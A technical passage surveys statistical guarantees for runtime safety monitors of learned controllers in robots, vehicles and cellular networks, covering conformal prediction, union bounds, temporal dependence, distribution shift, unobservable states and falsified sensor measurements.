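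Predicting further ahead reduces the number of terms. The water-tank monitor of Cleaveland and colleagues reports one probability of staying safe throughout several future steps. If such a monitor covered 30 seconds per prediction, an hour would need 120 predictions, and each could have a failure probability of only about 1 in 12,000. The monitor's calibration error would have to be even smaller, but the average bounds on calibration error that Mao and colleagues obtained were between 4% and 9%.

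### How dependence changes the risk

The union bound holds however errors at different steps are related, but the true risk depends heavily on that relationship. The table shows the chance of at least one error in a minute of driving (600 frames) when each frame has an error probability of 0.001.

| How the errors occur | Chance of an error within a minute |
|---|---|
| One fault that affects all 600 frames or none | 0.1% |
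| Bursts of 20 frames, such as two seconds of glare | about 3% |
| Independently in each frame | 45% |
| Exactly once every 1,000 frames, such as a camera that resets | 60% |

The union bound gives 60% in every case, which is never too low and is exact for the resetting camera. A designer who assumed independence would overestimate the risk from glare by a factor of fifteen but underestimate the risk from the resetting camera. Rarer incidents can also be worse. A single bad frame causes the gate to err for a tenth of a second, but during two seconds of glare a cart moving at 10 metres per second travels 20 metres.

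### Successive frames as calibration data

Dependence also affects calibration. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so they are not independent, and they are not exchangeable either, because shuffling them would turn a smooth video into a jumble.

Barber and Pananjady (2025) tried to explain in *Predictive inference for time series* why conformal prediction nevertheless often works well on such data. They simulated series in which each error is the sum of the latest *t* + 1 random numbers, so that neighbouring errors share all but one of them. They used *n* successive errors to set a limit that the next error should stay within 90% of the time. Across a million trials per setting, the limit held less than 90% of the time, and the shortfall seemed to grow in proportion to *t*/*n*.

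Their theorem confirms the pattern. It applies to a stationary series, meaning one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, and in its simplest form to a predictor that was trained on other data and uses only the current frame. For any gap of *τ* steps,

P(the next error is within the limit) ≥ 1 − *α* − *τ*/(*n* + 1) − 2*β*(*τ*).

Here *β*(*τ*) measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the series after the gap depends on the series before it. If the cart's distance errors are independent once they are more than two seconds apart, then *τ* = 20 gives *β*(20) = 0, and with 1,000 frames the loss is at most 2 percentage points. Barber and Pananjady also constructed series for which the loss is at least about a quarter of the bound, so a bound that holds for all such series can be at most about four times smaller.

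A loss of 2 percentage points hardly matters for a 90% limit, but it is far too large for a gate that makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Reducing the loss to 2.8 in 10 million would take 72 million successive frames, or 2,000 hours of recording. The theorem also covers only the next frame, so the designer would still have to apply the union bound.

In practice, *β*(*τ*) is rarely known. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, point out that it can be large even for very simple series. In their example, each new value is half the previous one plus the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1. The effect of each toss halves at every step and soon becomes negligible, but the binary digits of the current value still record every earlier toss. *β*(*τ*) therefore equals 1 for every gap, which makes the bound useless.

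Instead, Zhai and colleagues measure how much the later errors would change if a single random input had been different. They can calculate this from a model of the series. They use this measure to prove that the limit approaches the intended error rate as the training and calibration data grow, including for the coin-toss series. Their result still requires a stationary series and, like Barber and Pananjady's, covers one new observation.

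### Calibrating on whole runs

Designers can avoid the problem of dependent frames by treating each run as one calibration case:

1. Record *n* complete runs, each as long as the runs that the guarantee should cover.
2. For each run, keep only the largest error *S* = max *e*ₜ, where *e*ₜ is the error at step *t*.
3. Set the limit *q* from these *n* numbers by split conformal prediction, with *δ* as the allowed failure probability.

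If the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, then

P(*e*ₜ ≤ *q* for every *t* = 1, …, *T*) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

Errors within a run may depend on one another in any way. For *δ* = 0.01, the method needs 99 runs, compared with 3.6 million cases for the step-by-step approach.

The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new runs. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) makes the same point about its own whole-trajectory guarantee. With 99 runs, about one calibration set in twenty gives a limit that more than 3% of new runs exceed. The designer needs about 300 runs to be 95% confident that at most 1% of new runs will exceed the limit. If each run lasts an hour, this is the same 300 hours as before, but the frames within a run no longer need to be independent.

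The drawback is that *q* has to cover the worst frame of nearly every run. If the cart's camera is usually accurate to 0.2 metres but wrong by 3 metres once in a typical hour, *q* will be at least about 3 metres, and the gate will hand over 3 metres earlier throughout the run.

The same choice applies to planners, which predict several steps ahead at once. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which uses a robot that balances on a ball, sets a separate conformal limit on its prediction of an obstacle's position at each of *N* future steps, so the guarantee holds only for each step individually. Covering the whole prediction with the union bound means calibrating every step at *α*/*N*, which gives larger limits. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) also uses the union bound, and lists the caution this may cause as a subject for future work.

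Splitting a total risk of 5% evenly over twenty steps allows 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 recorded trajectories, compared with 19 if each trajectory gets a single score, its largest error. But predictions usually get worse further into the future, so a single limit would be unnecessarily wide for the first steps. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues therefore weight the error at each step before taking the largest, and use separate data to choose the weights, in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023). They tested this on predictions of pedestrians' paths and of an F-16's altitude. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* uses the method for its *K*-step guarantee.

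Each of these guarantees covers only one prediction. A planner that makes a prediction every tenth of a second makes 36,000 an hour, so the risk adds up unless the designer calibrates on complete runs.

### Calibrating before or after temporal operators

Many safety conditions cover a period of time, such as the cart staying at least 2 metres from the wall throughout the last second. Temporal operators combine the margins at individual moments into one margin for the whole period. "Always" takes the smallest of these margins, and "at least once" takes the largest.

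A designer can calibrate each estimate and then apply the operator, or apply the operator first and calibrate the result. Suppose the operator takes the smallest margin over three frames, where the true margins are 5, 4 and 3 metres and the monitor estimates 7, 4 and 3. Calibrating each estimate has to allow for the 2-metre error in the first frame, but calibrating the result does not, because the true and estimated minimums are both 3 metres.

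*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. At a simulated crossroads, a robot moved among three pedestrians, and the monitor's only input was small overhead images. One network estimated seven current margins, which the monitor stored and combined over time. Another directly estimated 70 minimum and maximum margins over different time windows. Calibration used 1,000 episodes and an allowed failure probability of 10%.

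The table shows how much each monitor had to subtract from its estimate of the robot's front margin for the "always" condition. A baseline used the union bound to divide the 10% among all frames in the window, with two-sided intervals.

| Steps back | Random time: union bound | Random time: before | Random time: after | Whole episode: before | Whole episode: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 6.67 | 5.78 |
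| 4 | 3.76 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 6.67 | 5.82 |
| 16 | 6.68 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 6.67 | 5.61 |

The random-time columns come from calibrating on one randomly chosen moment per episode. In these columns, calibrating after the operator gives a margin a quarter as large for the longest window, even though the network's task is harder, but does slightly worse for the shortest window. The whole-episode columns come from calibrating on the largest error in each episode, which gives a much stronger guarantee but requires a margin ten times as large for the longest window. The condition in fact always held, but the better monitor could certify only 37% of time steps, down from 87%.

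On Waymo recordings of real traffic, each 8.8 seconds long, calibrating after the operator again gave smaller margins at a random time than calibrating before it. For the whole episode, however, calibrating before the operator gave smaller margins, with 4.27 compared with 8.78 for the longest window. Hoxha and colleagues write that this reversal happened on both benchmarks, but their crossroads figures do not show it.

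The Waymo results also show that a random-time guarantee can hold even when a monitor misses a large share of violations. One condition was met in 96% of time steps. With random-time calibration, the monitor that calibrated after the operator wrongly certified 32% of the steps that violated this condition. This is compatible with a 10% limit because violations were rare. With whole-episode calibration, neither monitor wrongly certified any step in the tests, but both were sometimes useless. For example, the strictest combination of conditions was met in 34% of steps, and the monitors certified practically none of them.

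### Confidence sequences

A gate can also learn while the machine runs, for example by estimating a sensor's average error and adjusting its margin as measurements accumulate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one moment chosen in advance. If the gate recomputes the interval at every step, it will eventually rely on one that does not contain the true value.

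A confidence sequence is a series of sets *C*ₜ that hold at all times at once:

P(the true value is in *C*ₜ for every *t*) ≥ 1 − *Γ*.

A simple way to build one is to allow a failure probability of *Γ*/(*t*(*t* + 1)) at step *t*. These probabilities add up to *Γ* however long the run lasts, so the union bound remains useful. For the average of *t* independent measurements between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval of plus or minus

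√( ln(2*t*(*t* + 1)/*Γ*) / (2*t*) ).

After 10,000 measurements with *Γ* = 0.05, the interval's half-width is 0.033, compared with 0.014 for an interval that holds only at that step. More refined constructions give narrower intervals.

Wan and colleagues propose that the gate use a confidence sequence for the machine's state and admit only commands that are viable in every state in *C*ₜ. The estimation risk is then *Γ* for the whole run, rather than a separate risk at each step. Existing methods work for fixed quantities, in some cases even when earlier data influence which measurements the machine takes. But the cart's distance to the wall keeps changing, and Wan and colleagues note that extending the method to changing states requires further assumptions, which the designer must state.

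The risk of error also adds up across state variables. If a machine has 13 state variables with independent errors and a separate 95% interval for each, the chance that all 13 intervals are right is only 51%. To raise that chance to 95% when errors are normally distributed, each interval must extend 2.89 standard deviations on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

### Adaptive conformal inference

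The methods above assume that new data resemble the calibration data or follow a stated model. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop this assumption by adjusting the limit during operation. At step *t* the method uses the conformal limit for an error rate of *α*ₜ. It then observes the true value and sets errₜ to 1 if the value was outside the limit and to 0 otherwise. The update rule is

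*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *λ*(*α* − errₜ),

where *α* is the target error rate and *λ* is a step size. With *α* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.005, as in their experiment on share prices, each error lowers *α*ₜ by 0.0045 and so widens the next interval. Each step without an error raises it by 0.0005. The two effects balance when one step in ten is an error.

The proof is short. If *α*ₜ falls below 0, the method outputs an infinite interval, which always contains the true value, so *α*ₜ rises again. If *α*ₜ exceeds 1, the interval is empty and *α*ₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −*λ* and 1 + *λ*. The updates add up to the total change in *α*ₜ, which this range limits, and dividing by *λT* gives

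|share of errors in *T* steps − *α*| ≤ (max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *λ*) / (*λT*).

For the values above, the right-hand side is 181/*T*, so after an hour of driving, between 9.5% and 10.5% of the steps must have been errors, whatever the data.

For share prices this can be enough. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed *α* failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae's shares at the intended rate, while the adaptive intervals stayed close to that rate on average over two-year windows. For the cart, a 10% error rate means about 3,600 errors an hour, and the theorem does not determine when they occur. Ten in a row could fill the last second before the cart reaches a wall. A method can also have exactly the right error rate with useless intervals, by outputting an infinite interval in nine steps out of ten and an empty one in the tenth.

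The adjustment also comes after the error. Suppose the camera suddenly starts to overestimate distances by more than it ever did in calibration, and the calibration scores stay fixed. If *α*ₜ starts at 0.1, the interval becomes infinite and the gate stops relying on the camera only after 23 errors in a row. By then, a cart moving at 10 metres per second has travelled 23 metres.

Choosing a tiny *α* does not solve this, because the method reacts only after an error, and the first error could cause the crash. With *α* at 2.8 in 10 million, a single error would make the interval infinite for the next 3.6 million steps, or 100 hours, and the fallback would be in control for all of that time.

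Later versions adapt faster but still don't rule out an error at a particular step. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over shorter periods and removes the need to know the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past errors as new data arrive and keeps the long-run guarantee.

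### When a robot's world model is wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use adaptive conformal inference in a safety filter for robots with a world model. This is a network that turns camera images into compact representations and predicts how they will change. The robot learns from it a safety value, which estimates whether it can still avoid failure from a given representation. If the world model is wrong, the safety value may be too optimistic. In every control period, the filter does the following:

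1. It measures the distance *e*ₜ between the representation of the new image and the one that the world model predicted.
2. It updates a radius *q*ₜ by adaptive conformal inference and caps it at *q*ₘₐₓ.
3. It searches for the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted representation.
4. If this value is at or below a threshold, a learned safety policy takes over.

Cao and Bansal choose the cap from complete calibration runs. With probability at least 1 − *α*(cal), at most a share *α*(traj) of the errors in a new run exceed it. Their theorem then states that, with the same probability,

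share of steps in which *e*ₜ exceeds the radius ≤ *α* + *α*(traj) + (max(*α*, 1 − *α*) + *λ*) / (*λT*).

In the experiments on a physical robot arm, *α* was 0.2, *λ* was 0.05, and both *α*(traj) and *α*(cal) were 0.25, with 15 steps a second. For a ten-second run, the theorem guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 56% of the steps. For runs of up to two seconds, the limit is above 100%, so the theorem rules nothing out.

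The theorem does not limit failures. The prediction may be outside the radius at the step where an intervention is needed. Even when it is inside, safety depends on whether the learned safety value is correct, the search finds that value's lowest point, and the safety policy works. Cao and Bansal prove none of these. They state that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal safety guarantee. They add that runs with the filter on may differ from the calibration runs, which would break exchangeability.

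The test results were nevertheless good. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Filters based on disagreement between networks, or on the consistency of the safety value, barely reacted, and the car hit an obstacle. The new filter detected the prediction error and steered the car away in time. In a simulated task with a robot arm, a filter based on network disagreement had fewer failures when the world model's timing was wrong or its images were delayed, but it often stalled before finishing.

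The physical arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings under each of three conditions with four filters, for a total of 480 runs. When the world model received images that were ten frames old, the best competing filter rescued only half as many of the failed recordings as theirs. These samples are small for a safety claim. Even if a filter rescued all 20 failed recordings, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 14% of such cases.

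### What each method guarantees

In the table, an error means the true value falls outside the method's limit. "None" means the method gives no useful limit of that kind.

| Method | Main assumption | Error at a given step | Average over time | Any error in a run of *T* steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Each new step is exchangeable with the calibration cases | At most *α* | Expected share at most *α* | At most *Tα* |
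| Union bound with *α* = *δ*/*T* | The limit *δ*/*T* holds at every step | At most *δ*/*T* | Expected share at most *δ*/*T* | At most *δ* |
| Largest error of each run | Exchangeable runs | At most *δ* | Expected share at most *δ* | At most *δ* |
| One random time per run | Exchangeable runs | None | Expected share at most *α* | At most *Tα* |
| Weak-dependence bound, recalibrated at every step | Stationary series whose dependence fades | At most *α* + *τ*/(*n* + 1) + 2*β*(*τ*) | The same, for the expected share | At most *T* times that |
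| Confidence sequence | A noise model, and a fixed quantity or a model of how it changes | At most *Γ* | Expected share at most *Γ* | At most *Γ*, however long the run |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The system observes each error afterwards | None | Actual share approaches *α* in every run | None |
| Cao and Bansal's theorem | Exchangeable runs, and the system observes each error afterwards | None | Actual share limited, with probability 1 − *α*(cal) | None |

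## Distribution shift and hidden states

Most of the guarantees in the previous section assume that the machine meets the same conditions in operation as during calibration. The gate can break this assumption, because it changes how the machine moves and therefore which images the camera takes. Some dangers also do not appear in the sensor data, so calibration cannot help with them.

### How far a failure probability can rise

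Let *P* be the distribution of the calibration cases and *Q* the distribution of the cases in operation. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over all events *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same case. One possible event is that the camera overestimates the distance to the wall by more than the limit *q*. If this has probability at most *α* under *P*, then

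*Q*(error > *q*) ≤ *P*(error > *q*) + TV(*P*, *Q*) ≤ *α* + TV(*P*, *Q*).

In split conformal prediction, *q* depends on the calibration data. The first inequality holds for each possible calibration set, so averaging over all of them gives the same bound. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this version for a filter on a car's cruise control.

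Suppose that *α* is 1% and that 2% of the images in operation show glare, which never occurred during calibration. The distance is then 0.02, and the failure probability is at most 3%. If the camera is wrong in every image with glare, the true probability is 2.98%, almost equal to the bound. For a gate that needs an error rate of 2.8 in 10 million per step, the same shift would raise the bound about 70,000-fold.

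The distance can be much larger for whole runs than for single frames. Suppose glare never appears in the calibration runs but appears independently in one frame out of a thousand in deployment. The distance for a single frame is only 0.001, but 45% of one-minute runs in deployment contain at least one frame with glare, so the distance between the two distributions of runs is 0.45. A limit calibrated to fail in 1% of runs could then fail in up to 46%.

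### Why designers rarely know the distance

To compute the total variation distance, a designer needs to know how likely each image is under both distributions. Counting images can't supply these probabilities, because two sets of 10,000 camera images will have no image in common, and the distance would come out as 1 even if nothing had changed. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating the distance without these probabilities impractical, and proposes other bounds that use unlabelled data collected during operation.

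A designer can at least detect a large distance. If a classifier can tell calibration images from an equal number of operating images with 60% accuracy, the distance is at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. But a classifier that does no better than chance doesn't show that the distance is small, since a better classifier might succeed.

The camera's errors are easier to compare than its images because each error is a single number. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) bounds the loss with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and is often much smaller than the total variation distance. But estimating it requires errors measured in operation, and a designer who has enough of those could recalibrate instead. Zhou and colleagues list the distance in their own theorem as assumed, not estimated.

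### How the gate changes the data

When the cart brakes hard, its nose dips and the camera image shows more floor. Suppose the designer calibrated the camera while the network drove alone and rarely braked hard. With the gate in place, the fallback repeatedly brakes hard near the wall, so images that were rare in calibration become common, and they appear when an error in the distance matters most. Changing the gate's threshold changes the mix of images again, so data from an earlier threshold may not represent the new system either.

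Retraining the network has the same effect. This weakens one of the main advantages of Simplex, which is that a new controller needs no new proof. Wan and colleagues point out that conformal limits calibrated on one controller's runs do not automatically hold for another. Hard limits on sensor noise still hold for a new controller, because they do not depend on how the controller chooses its commands.

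The shift can also impair the learned controller. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms whose networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. When a safety filter steered the arm around an obstacle, the arm could reach positions that its training demonstrations did not cover, and then fail at its task. Training on demonstrations that reached the same goal by different paths raised the rate of safe success from 0% to as much as 90%.

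Their argument is that if the new demonstrations are closer to the filtered runs than the old ones, a mixture of both is closer than the old ones alone. For instance, if the old data are at a distance of 0.6 and the new data at 0.4, an equal mixture is at a distance of at most 0.5. That reduction may help a robot finish its task, but a distance of 0.5 would be far too large for a calibration guarantee. The designer also can't check in advance that the new demonstrations will be closer. Huang and colleagues call matching the filtered distribution directly "generally infeasible", because that distribution depends on the policy, the filter and the environment.

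### An ensemble of safety filters

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) ran into this problem in a simulated overtaking task with ten state variables. A car had to pass a slower one without leaving the road or hitting an oncoming car. Its main controller was a hand-written program that ignored other traffic. The fallback was a learned safety policy with a learned Hamilton-Jacobi value function, which estimates how far the policy can keep the car from danger.

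They calibrated the value function as follows:

1. Drive many runs, handing over to the safety policy whenever the predicted value of the next state is zero or less.
2. Pick one random state from each run, giving 10,000 states.
3. Simulate the safety policy from each of these states, and record by how much the value function overestimated the result.
4. Compute the conformal limit *q* of these errors for *α* = 0.06.
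5. In operation, hand over whenever the predicted value is *q* or less.

The last step changes the rule under which the data were collected. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this may violate exchangeability. They trained five value functions that differed only in their random starting weights, and ran 50 trials with each.

| Filter | Limit *q* | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
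| Value function 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Value function 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Value function 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Value function 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Value function 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Ensemble, choosing the safest policy at every step | – | 4% |
| Ensemble, keeping one policy until the main controller returns | – | 6% |

The filter with the largest safety margin had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. The safety policy had learned mainly from states in which the main controller was about to enter danger, but a large margin triggers the handover much earlier, in states the policy had rarely encountered. For the same reason, lowering *α* did not steadily reduce violations, though with 50 trials per setting some of this may be chance.

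The ensemble performed almost as well as its best member even though it included a bad one. However, its rule leaves the main controller in charge as long as at least one of the five value functions, after subtracting its limit, rates the next state as safe. If each limit fails with probability 6%, the chance that at least one of the five fails can be as high as 30%, so the 6% figure does not carry over to the ensemble. A controller that tries again has the same problem.

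Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second phase that doesn't rely on the first. They fix the complete switching system, run it from *N* new random starting states and count the runs *k* that fail. The usual 95% lower confidence limit on the probability of a safe run is then the 5% point of a Beta(*N* − *k*, *k* + 1) distribution. With two failures in 50 runs, the failure rate could be as high as 12% at that confidence level. The limit accounts for the shift caused by switching, because the new runs include it, but it applies only to this exact system and to starting states drawn in the same way.

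### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to collect new data with the gate in place, which assumes that the gate stays fixed afterwards. If the designer uses the new data to adjust the margin, the machine will move differently and the data will be out of date again. Zhou and colleagues note that this requires fresh calibration or another bound. The designer can avoid repeating the problem by using the last set of runs only to measure the failure rate. The next section describes a matched data-collection procedure for a taxiing aircraft.

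Designers can also reweight old data. If hard braking accounts for 2% of the calibration images but 20% of those in operation, each braking image gets a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of about 0.8. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, covers such weighted methods. The designer has to know the new frequencies and assume that the camera's errors on each kind of image have not changed. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, in this case from 1,000 images to about 380. If calibration included no braking images, reweighting cannot make up for them.

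When the exact weights are unknown, the designer can still give less weight to cases that seem less relevant, such as older ones. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the resulting loss by a weighted sum of total variation distances. The loss stays small if cases with large distances get small weights, but the designer has to judge which cases those are.

A third option is to widen the margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) considers robots whose surroundings react to them, so changing the policy changes the data. The method adds an allowance *M* to the old limit *q*. If the new policy can increase the error by at most *M* from any starting state, the error exceeds *q* + *M* only from states where it already exceeded *q*, so the failure probability does not rise. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative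 Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same idea to control barrier functions. Both methods need a bound on how much a change of policy can change the error. This bound is hard to get for a gate that switches abruptly, because a tiny change in the threshold may activate a different controller and send the machine along a different path.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) guards against a change in the noise by planning for the worst noise distribution it allows for. It also assumes a backup policy that keeps the system in a safe region with probability at least 1 − *α*. To limit the total risk to *ε*, the filter accepts only plans whose failure probability is at most (*ε* − *α*)/(1 − *α*), which is about 0.04 when *ε* = 0.05 and *α* = 0.01. This limit applies to each plan separately, so bounding the risk over a long run again requires the union bound.

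A robust filter can work well when its assumptions fit. In Zhou and colleagues' 2,400 simulated drives, a barrier function filter with a single model of the car kept the required gap to the car ahead in 74.4% of cases. Adding an adaptive conformal margin and several candidate models raised this to 94.3%. A filter that enforced its limits for all eight combinations of two masses, two slopes and two actuator strengths reached 99.0%. All four test conditions were among those eight combinations, so the result does not show how this filter would perform in a condition outside them.

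### When two states look alike

More data can correct a bad calibration, but it cannot reveal what the sensors do not measure. Suppose the cart's brakes slow it by 5 metres per second squared on a dry floor but only 2.5 on a wet one, and the two floors look almost the same to the camera. At 10 metres per second, the cart needs 10 metres to stop on the dry floor and 20 on the wet one. With 20.5 metres left, the network's proposed command would hold the cart's speed for another tenth of a second. The cart would then have 19.5 metres left, which is enough to stop on the dry floor but too little to avoid a collision on the wet one.

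Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any gate can do in this situation. Let *x* and *x*′ be two states, and let *u* be a command that is viable in *x* but not in *x*′. The theorem uses three numbers:

- *ᾱ* bounds the probability of wrongful admission, meaning that the gate admits a nonviable command when the state is *x*′.
- *β* bounds the probability of wrongful refusal, meaning that the gate refuses *u* when the state is *x*.
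- *d* is the distinguishability of the two states, which is the total variation distance between the observations they produce.

For every gate,

*ᾱ* + *β* + *d* ≥ 1.

The proof takes three steps:

1. In state *x*′, admitting *u* is a wrongful admission, so the gate admits *u* with probability at most *ᾱ*.
2. The gate decides from its observations, perhaps with some random numbers of its own. The probability that it admits *u* can therefore differ between the two states by at most *d*, so in state *x* it is at most *ᾱ* + *d*.
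3. In state *x*, the gate admits *u* with probability at least 1 − *β*. So 1 − *β* ≤ *ᾱ* + *d*, which rearranges to the theorem.

If the distinguishability of the two floors is 0.1, even the best guess from the camera data is right only 55% of the time when both floors are equally common. A gate that limits wrongful admission to 0.01 must then refuse at least 89% of the time on the dry floor, where letting the cart hold its speed is harmless. A larger network or better calibration cannot change this, because the proof does not depend on how the gate processes its observations.

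Watching for longer can help if the floors differ at all. Wan and colleagues show that *d* is at most *s*√*T*/2 after *T* measurements, if the measurements depend linearly on the state and have independent, normally distributed noise. Here *s* is the difference between the two states in one measurement, in units of the noise. If *s* = 0.02, reducing wrongful refusals to 10% at the same *ᾱ* takes at least 7,921 measurements, or 13 minutes at ten per second. If *s* = 0, waiting doesn't help. The gate may also probe, for instance by braking briefly and measuring how quickly the cart slows down. The theorem still holds, but *d* then includes the information from the probe.

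### Staying safe without knowing the state

The theorem still allows safe operation. Wan and colleagues describe three ways to achieve it, which would work as follows for the cart.

The designer can prove that the dangerous state never occurs, for example by showing that the cart only drives in a hall that is always dry. The gate then doesn't need to handle wet floors, but the guarantee depends on that proof.

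If wet floors are possible, the gate can treat every floor as wet, just as the setwise sound gate described earlier allows for the worst measurement errors. It then hands over at about 21 metres instead of 11 when the network commands a constant speed of 10 metres per second. This keeps the cart safe without having to detect whether the floor is wet, but the cart loses time on dry floors.

If no proposed command is viable in every possible state, the gate hands over to the fallback. The fallback must then work in all those states, so the designer has to verify the cart's braking for wet floors too. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker rule for simulated insulin dosing, where the controller cannot observe meals directly. If every dose appears too risky, the system picks the one with the lowest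 predicted risk. The system kept simulated adults' blood sugar in the target range 82% of the time, but nothing verifies that the lowest-risk dose is safe.

### World models that miss the danger

A network that learns its own description of the state from images may leave out a quantity that the images don't show. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot arm holding a pan of wax that must not get hotter than 72°C over a hotplate. They compared two safety filters that used learned world models, one trained on colour images alone and the other on colour and infrared images. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of them.

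An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden much of this problem. A simple classifier using the colour images was right about whether the wax was too hot in 87% of cases, compared with 97% using infrared. But most cases were safe, and when safe and unsafe cases counted equally, accuracy with colour images fell to 63%. Kim and colleagues estimated that the colour images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about safety, while infrared removed 80%.

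They then trained a third world model to predict infrared images from colour images. Its filter used only the colour camera at runtime and lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It usually lifted the pan earlier than the filter with infrared did, and the temperature at that point varied more. The model seems to have learned that lifting the pan helps, but the training could not add temperature information that the colour images lacked.

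In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera clearly showed any spill, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues then calibrated both models to allow about 12% of spills, and tested each with 50 full and 50 empty bottles.

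| Sensors | Pours allowed, full bottle | Pours allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made both filters about equally safe, but the camera-only filter refused 82% of the harmless pours. Taken at face value, its rates of wrongful admission and refusal add up to 0.96. By Wan and colleagues' theorem, the camera's distinguishability could therefore have been as low as 0.04. With the touch sensor, it must have been at least 0.46.

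### Falsified measurements

An attacker can deliberately make two states look alike. Suppose the cart has four distance sensors, two of which read 5 metres and two 15 metres. If an attacker could control any two of them, either distance could be the true one. With a fifth sensor, the majority reading would always be correct, because the attacker could falsify at most two of the five.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, extends this reasoning to mobile phone networks in which a learned controller balances the load between radio cells. The model is linear:

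*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ + *w*ₜ,  *y*ₜ = *Cx*ₜ + *v*ₜ + *a*ₜ.

Here *x*ₜ contains each cell's deviation from its target load, where a deviation of 1 means overload, and *u*ₜ contains the controller's commands. The disturbances are *w*ₜ, the measurements are *y*ₜ, and the measurement noise is *v*ₜ. The attacker adds arbitrary false values *a*ₜ to a fixed set of at most *q* measurement channels and can also influence the learned controller.

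The main theorem assumes no noise and no delay, and it covers monitors that do not intervene until the state has left a trigger region. Such a monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the remaining channels still determine the state after any 2*q* channels are removed, a property called 2*q*-sparse observability. Without this property, some change in the state shows up on at most 2*q* channels. The attacker cancels it on half of them, and the readings on the other half then look like an attack on a safe system. The attack also requires that the learned controller be able to push the system in that hidden direction, which it could not do in the six-cell example with only one or two actuators.

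Al-Eryani simulated a ring of six cells, with six channels based on phone reports and two based on counters inside the base stations. This network can withstand one false channel, but the attack used two.

| Monitor | Largest deviation (overload at 1) | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts one possible state, which the attacker selects | 52.9 | Never |
| Uses an ordinary least-squares estimate | 0.770 | Step 14 |
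| Hands over whenever the possible states disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Hands over when any possible state is outside the trigger region | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| The same, but without projecting older measurements forward | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The monitor assumes the worst case, handing over to the fallback when any possible state is outside the trigger region. Without noise, this monitor always prevents overload, provided the fallback works and the monitor keeps its estimates up to date. But an attacker who drives the load up to the edge of the trigger region can force the fallback to take over at any time, so users may get worse service.

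With noise of total size at most *v̄* over the monitor's observation window, the set of possible states grows. The monitor is still safe, but it avoids needless handovers only if

*γ* ≥ 2*v̄* / (*τ* − *τ*₀).

The margin *γ* measures how clearly the least visible safety-relevant change still shows after any 2*q* channels are removed. The monitor hands control to the fallback when the deviation reaches *τ*, and the learned controller should keep control up to *τ*₀. With *γ* = 0.913, *τ* = 0.3 and *τ*₀ = 0.2, the system tolerates noise of up to about 0.046.

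The requirement gets weaker if safety depends on only part of the state. The simulated network could withstand two false channels instead of one when only the overload of a single cell mattered, and three when only the total load mattered. Adding a third trusted base-station counter helped even more. The three counters determined the whole state on their own, so all six phone-based channels could be false.

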